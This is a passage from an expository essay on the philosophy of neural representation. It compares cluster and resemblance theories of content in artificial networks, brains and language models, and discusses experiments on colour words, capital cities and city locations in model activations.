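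The rule blocks some easy ways of explaining mistakes away. Samples that the network still gets wrong after training don't count, so an orange tile that it still puts in the red cluster can't change the cluster's content to "red or this shade of orange". All the red samples also share the property of being red or blue or green or yellow, but Shea excludes it because properties like that play no part in causal laws.

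Shea assigns contents to clusters only where this helps to explain how a network classifies new samples correctly. One network learned to separate photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs without tanks, then failed badly on a new batch. In the original batch, all the photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon. The network had learned to respond to the light, so saying that its clusters represented tanks would not explain its results.

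The cluster theory has two versions. On the stronger one, every point in a cluster has the same content, so it makes no difference that the tile produced (1, 0) rather than (0, 0). On the more modest one, only the centres of clusters have basic contents, and the content of every other point is a combination of these. That would bring Shea's view closer to Churchland's, because (1, 0) could then count as mostly red and partly orange.

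The cluster theory gives definite truth conditions, and two networks of different widths can have clusters with exactly the same content, so it directly meets two of Fodor and Lepore's demands. But the contents are very simple. A cluster can represent that whatever is in front of the network is red, but not that Nixon is dead, because it has no separate part for Nixon. The theory also takes the meaning of the outputs for granted, since the output unit represents red only because the network's designer decided that it should. Shea suggests that in animals, purposes that evolved by natural selection could take the designer's place.

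Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie instead base meaning on a resemblance between the whole set of states and the things represented. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends further as the room gets hotter. Curvature and temperature are different properties, but the order of the strip's curvatures matches the order of temperatures. In the same way, the arrangement of a network's points can match the arrangement of colours. The point (1, 0) then represents the colour in the corresponding place, a third of the way from red to orange. Like Churchland, O'Brien and Opie would call the state inaccurate, but they don't have to decide which causes determine what it represents.

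Resemblance and cluster theories disagree most sharply about network C, in which orange and blue are swapped. On a pure resemblance theory, C represents every blue tile as orange, even if its next layer compensates so that every tile ends up in the right pile, while on Shea's theory it represents blue tiles as blue.

If C only sorts tiles, Shea has the more plausible answer, since it would be odd to say that a network is always wrong about blue when it never puts a blue tile in the wrong pile. But if C also had to use the distances between its points to judge which colours look most alike, it would wrongly judge red to be more like blue than like orange. So whether C's arrangement misrepresents the colours seems to depend on what C does with it.

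### Structure is cheap

A more general objection to resemblance also leads to the question of use. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised it against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose we pair five points in an activation space with five coins, in any way we like, and call two coins "linked" if their points are close together. The links among the coins then mirror the closeness among the points exactly, and any other five things would work as well as the coins. So if all we claim is that some relation among the coins mirrors a given relation among the points, we have claimed only that there are enough coins.

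Requiring a genuine relation, such as distance or similarity of colour, rules out relations made up for the purpose. Shea relies on a similar distinction to exclude "red or blue or green or yellow". But this requirement isn't enough, because the world contains a great many genuine relations too. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a case in which the distances between points in a frog's neural activation space happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, even though the frog doesn't represent the asteroids.

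Newman's problem arises when someone infers from "these states have the same structure as colours" that "these states are about colours". It doesn't undermine the distance-matrix correlation as a comparison between two networks, because Laakso and Cottrell decide beforehand which relation to measure, and the inputs determine which points to pair. A high score is therefore a finding that could have been false.

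The usual reply is that a system must use, or "exploit", the correspondence. Artiga (2026) describes this as one of the key features said to make a mechanism a clear case of representation, and lists O'Brien and Opie among its many defenders. The best-known example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Cells there each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. Several models of route planning suggest that the brain can activate these cells in sequence while the rat stays still, and so find the shortest route to a goal. The more closely the connections among the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings, the better the plan.

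Williams divides the requirement into two questions. The first is whether the system's later processing responds to the internal relation at all. Neurons might differ slightly in shade, in a pattern that happens to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second is whether the system succeeds because the internal relation matches the external one. The frog's brain may well respond to distances in its own activation space, but the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved, so its success doesn't depend on the match.

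In a network that only sorts colours, the next layer has to tell the clusters apart. If we moved the orange cluster further from the blue one without crossing any boundary, the network would sort the tiles as well as before. The network therefore uses its division into clusters and not the exact distances between them, which favours Shea's view over Churchland's.

The networks that learned about a disease of canaries, by contrast, did use the finer arrangement, since the angles and lengths of their hidden activation vectors determined their outputs for whales and roses. If content requires use, Churchland's theory may hold for systems that generalise from one thing to similar things but not for systems that only sort. It would also be wrong about any distance that makes no difference to a system's output.

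### What brain comparisons leave open

When neuroscientists compare distance matrices, they usually haven't tested whether the brain uses the distances. Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, calls what the method finds "proxy vehicles" and "provisional representations". A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so a pattern of voxels can at best stand in for the patterns that other parts of the brain respond to, though it may have the same structure.

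In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) agree that the representations are provisional. They add that each entry in a matrix is a single number. If a volunteer looks at a banana and an armadillo, the entry records how different the two responses were, but not how the brain registers the armadillo's parts.

Mamak and Miłkowski are more optimistic about the large-scale pattern. In both people and macaques, responses to living things cluster apart from responses to lifeless ones, and faces form a cluster of their own. One wouldn't expect this from an arbitrary code. In a computer, for instance, similar items needn't have similar memory addresses. Mamak and Miłkowski think such consistent clusters are unlikely to be a coincidence. They may be right, but a meaningful arrangement can also come from a feature that has little to do with the meaning. Dujmović and colleagues built networks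 that matched the brain's distances while responding to a single added pixel.

Mamak and Miłkowski argue that a pattern becomes a representation only if later processes use it to guide action and the system can detect its own errors, for example by comparing several sources of information. If a frog swallows a dummy fly and never detects a conflict between what it saw and what it felt on its tongue, then on their view its visual signal may not represent a fly at all. By the same standard, Network A hasn't misrepresented the tile it misplaced, because nothing in the network detects after training that the tile was orange.

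This seems too strict for an artificial network, whose designer has already decided what counts as a mistake. It is more useful for animals, because nobody has decided this for them. The errors an animal can detect would then limit what its states could be about.

They also argue that one pattern of neural activity can have several contents at once. It might carry information about shape for one part of the brain and about motion for another. If so, a complete description of a point's place in activation space wouldn't determine a single content, because the content would vary with the process that responds to the pattern.

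### Colour words in a language model

Language models are a harder test, because many were trained only on text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders convincingly. It has never come across a coconut, so Bender and Koller deny that it understands messages about coconuts. Some philosophers have replied that the octopus could still have internal states whose structure mirrors the world.

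Colour words provide some evidence for this reply. According to Williams, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the models' activations with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which similar-looking colours lie close together, and found a modest but statistically significant match with both of their comparison methods. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the models had never seen a colour.

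Williams warns that a model with this arrangement may not represent colours, because the match could be a side effect. The way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" partly reflects how the colours look. A model could succeed by mirroring these patterns of word use, and its states would then mirror the colours too, even if the model didn't use that resemblance. To claim that the states are about colours and not just words, one would have to show that the model uses the match with the colours.

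It is easier to test whether models respond to relations between their own states at all. Williams describes experiments by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on how language models name capital cities. Given the example of France and Paris and then asked about Poland, a model adds a vector to its activations in some of its middle or later layers, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other countries. It pushed the model from China towards Beijing and from Somalia towards Mogadishu. The method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers.

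Williams speculates that the model computes the step from "France" to "Paris" in its activation space and applies the same step to "Poland". If so, the model responds to a relation between points. But the comparison with CIELAB is about distances, and responding to a particular step doesn't show that a model responds to distances in general. We would need a separate experiment to test that.

### What counts as success for a language model?

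It is harder to say whether matching the real world helps a model succeed, because that depends on what the model is supposed to do. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would give the wrong capital but correctly predict the word people are most likely to write next.

Williams answers the question by looking at the model's training. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and it has kept this habit because such things have usually been food, so a snap succeeds when it catches food. In the first stage of a language model's training, the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable, so success means predicting text. Many models then go through another stage, in which people rate their answers, partly for honesty and helpfulness. Williams argues that success for these models can include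 getting the facts right.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so in the Kraków story, those who had missed the news would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Still, people's beliefs about capitals and colours mostly come from contact with the facts, directly or through others, so their ratings usually favour true answers. Some models also take in pictures or control robots, so they aren't limited to text.

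Even a model that only predicts text could use the structure of the world to do so. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out the real capital and then give a different answer. So we can't infer from the model's task which correspondence it exploits. Williams proposes comparing two changes to the arrangement of its activations, one that matches the real world more closely and one that matches the statistics of words more closely, to see which improves its performance more. This requires cases where the world and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

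Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this experiment with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained a simple program to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. When a prompt mentioned a city, they then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that went with its real location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at saying which country the city was in. Pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

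This is better evidence that the models use the arrangement than any similarity score, because when the researchers changed the arrangement, the answers changed too. Williams objects that both models had been trained only to predict text, so the researchers should have tested whether the answers became less probable as text, not whether they became less true. Williams also points out that the researchers did not try the rival change, which would move the arrangement towards or away from the statistics of words.

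The same design would work for colours. One could move a model's activation for "violet" towards violet's position among the colours people see, or towards the position predicted from the word's use in texts, where the two differ. One could then ask the model which of two other colours violet looks more like. If moving the activation towards the perceived position improved the answers more, the model would be using a likeness to the colours themselves.
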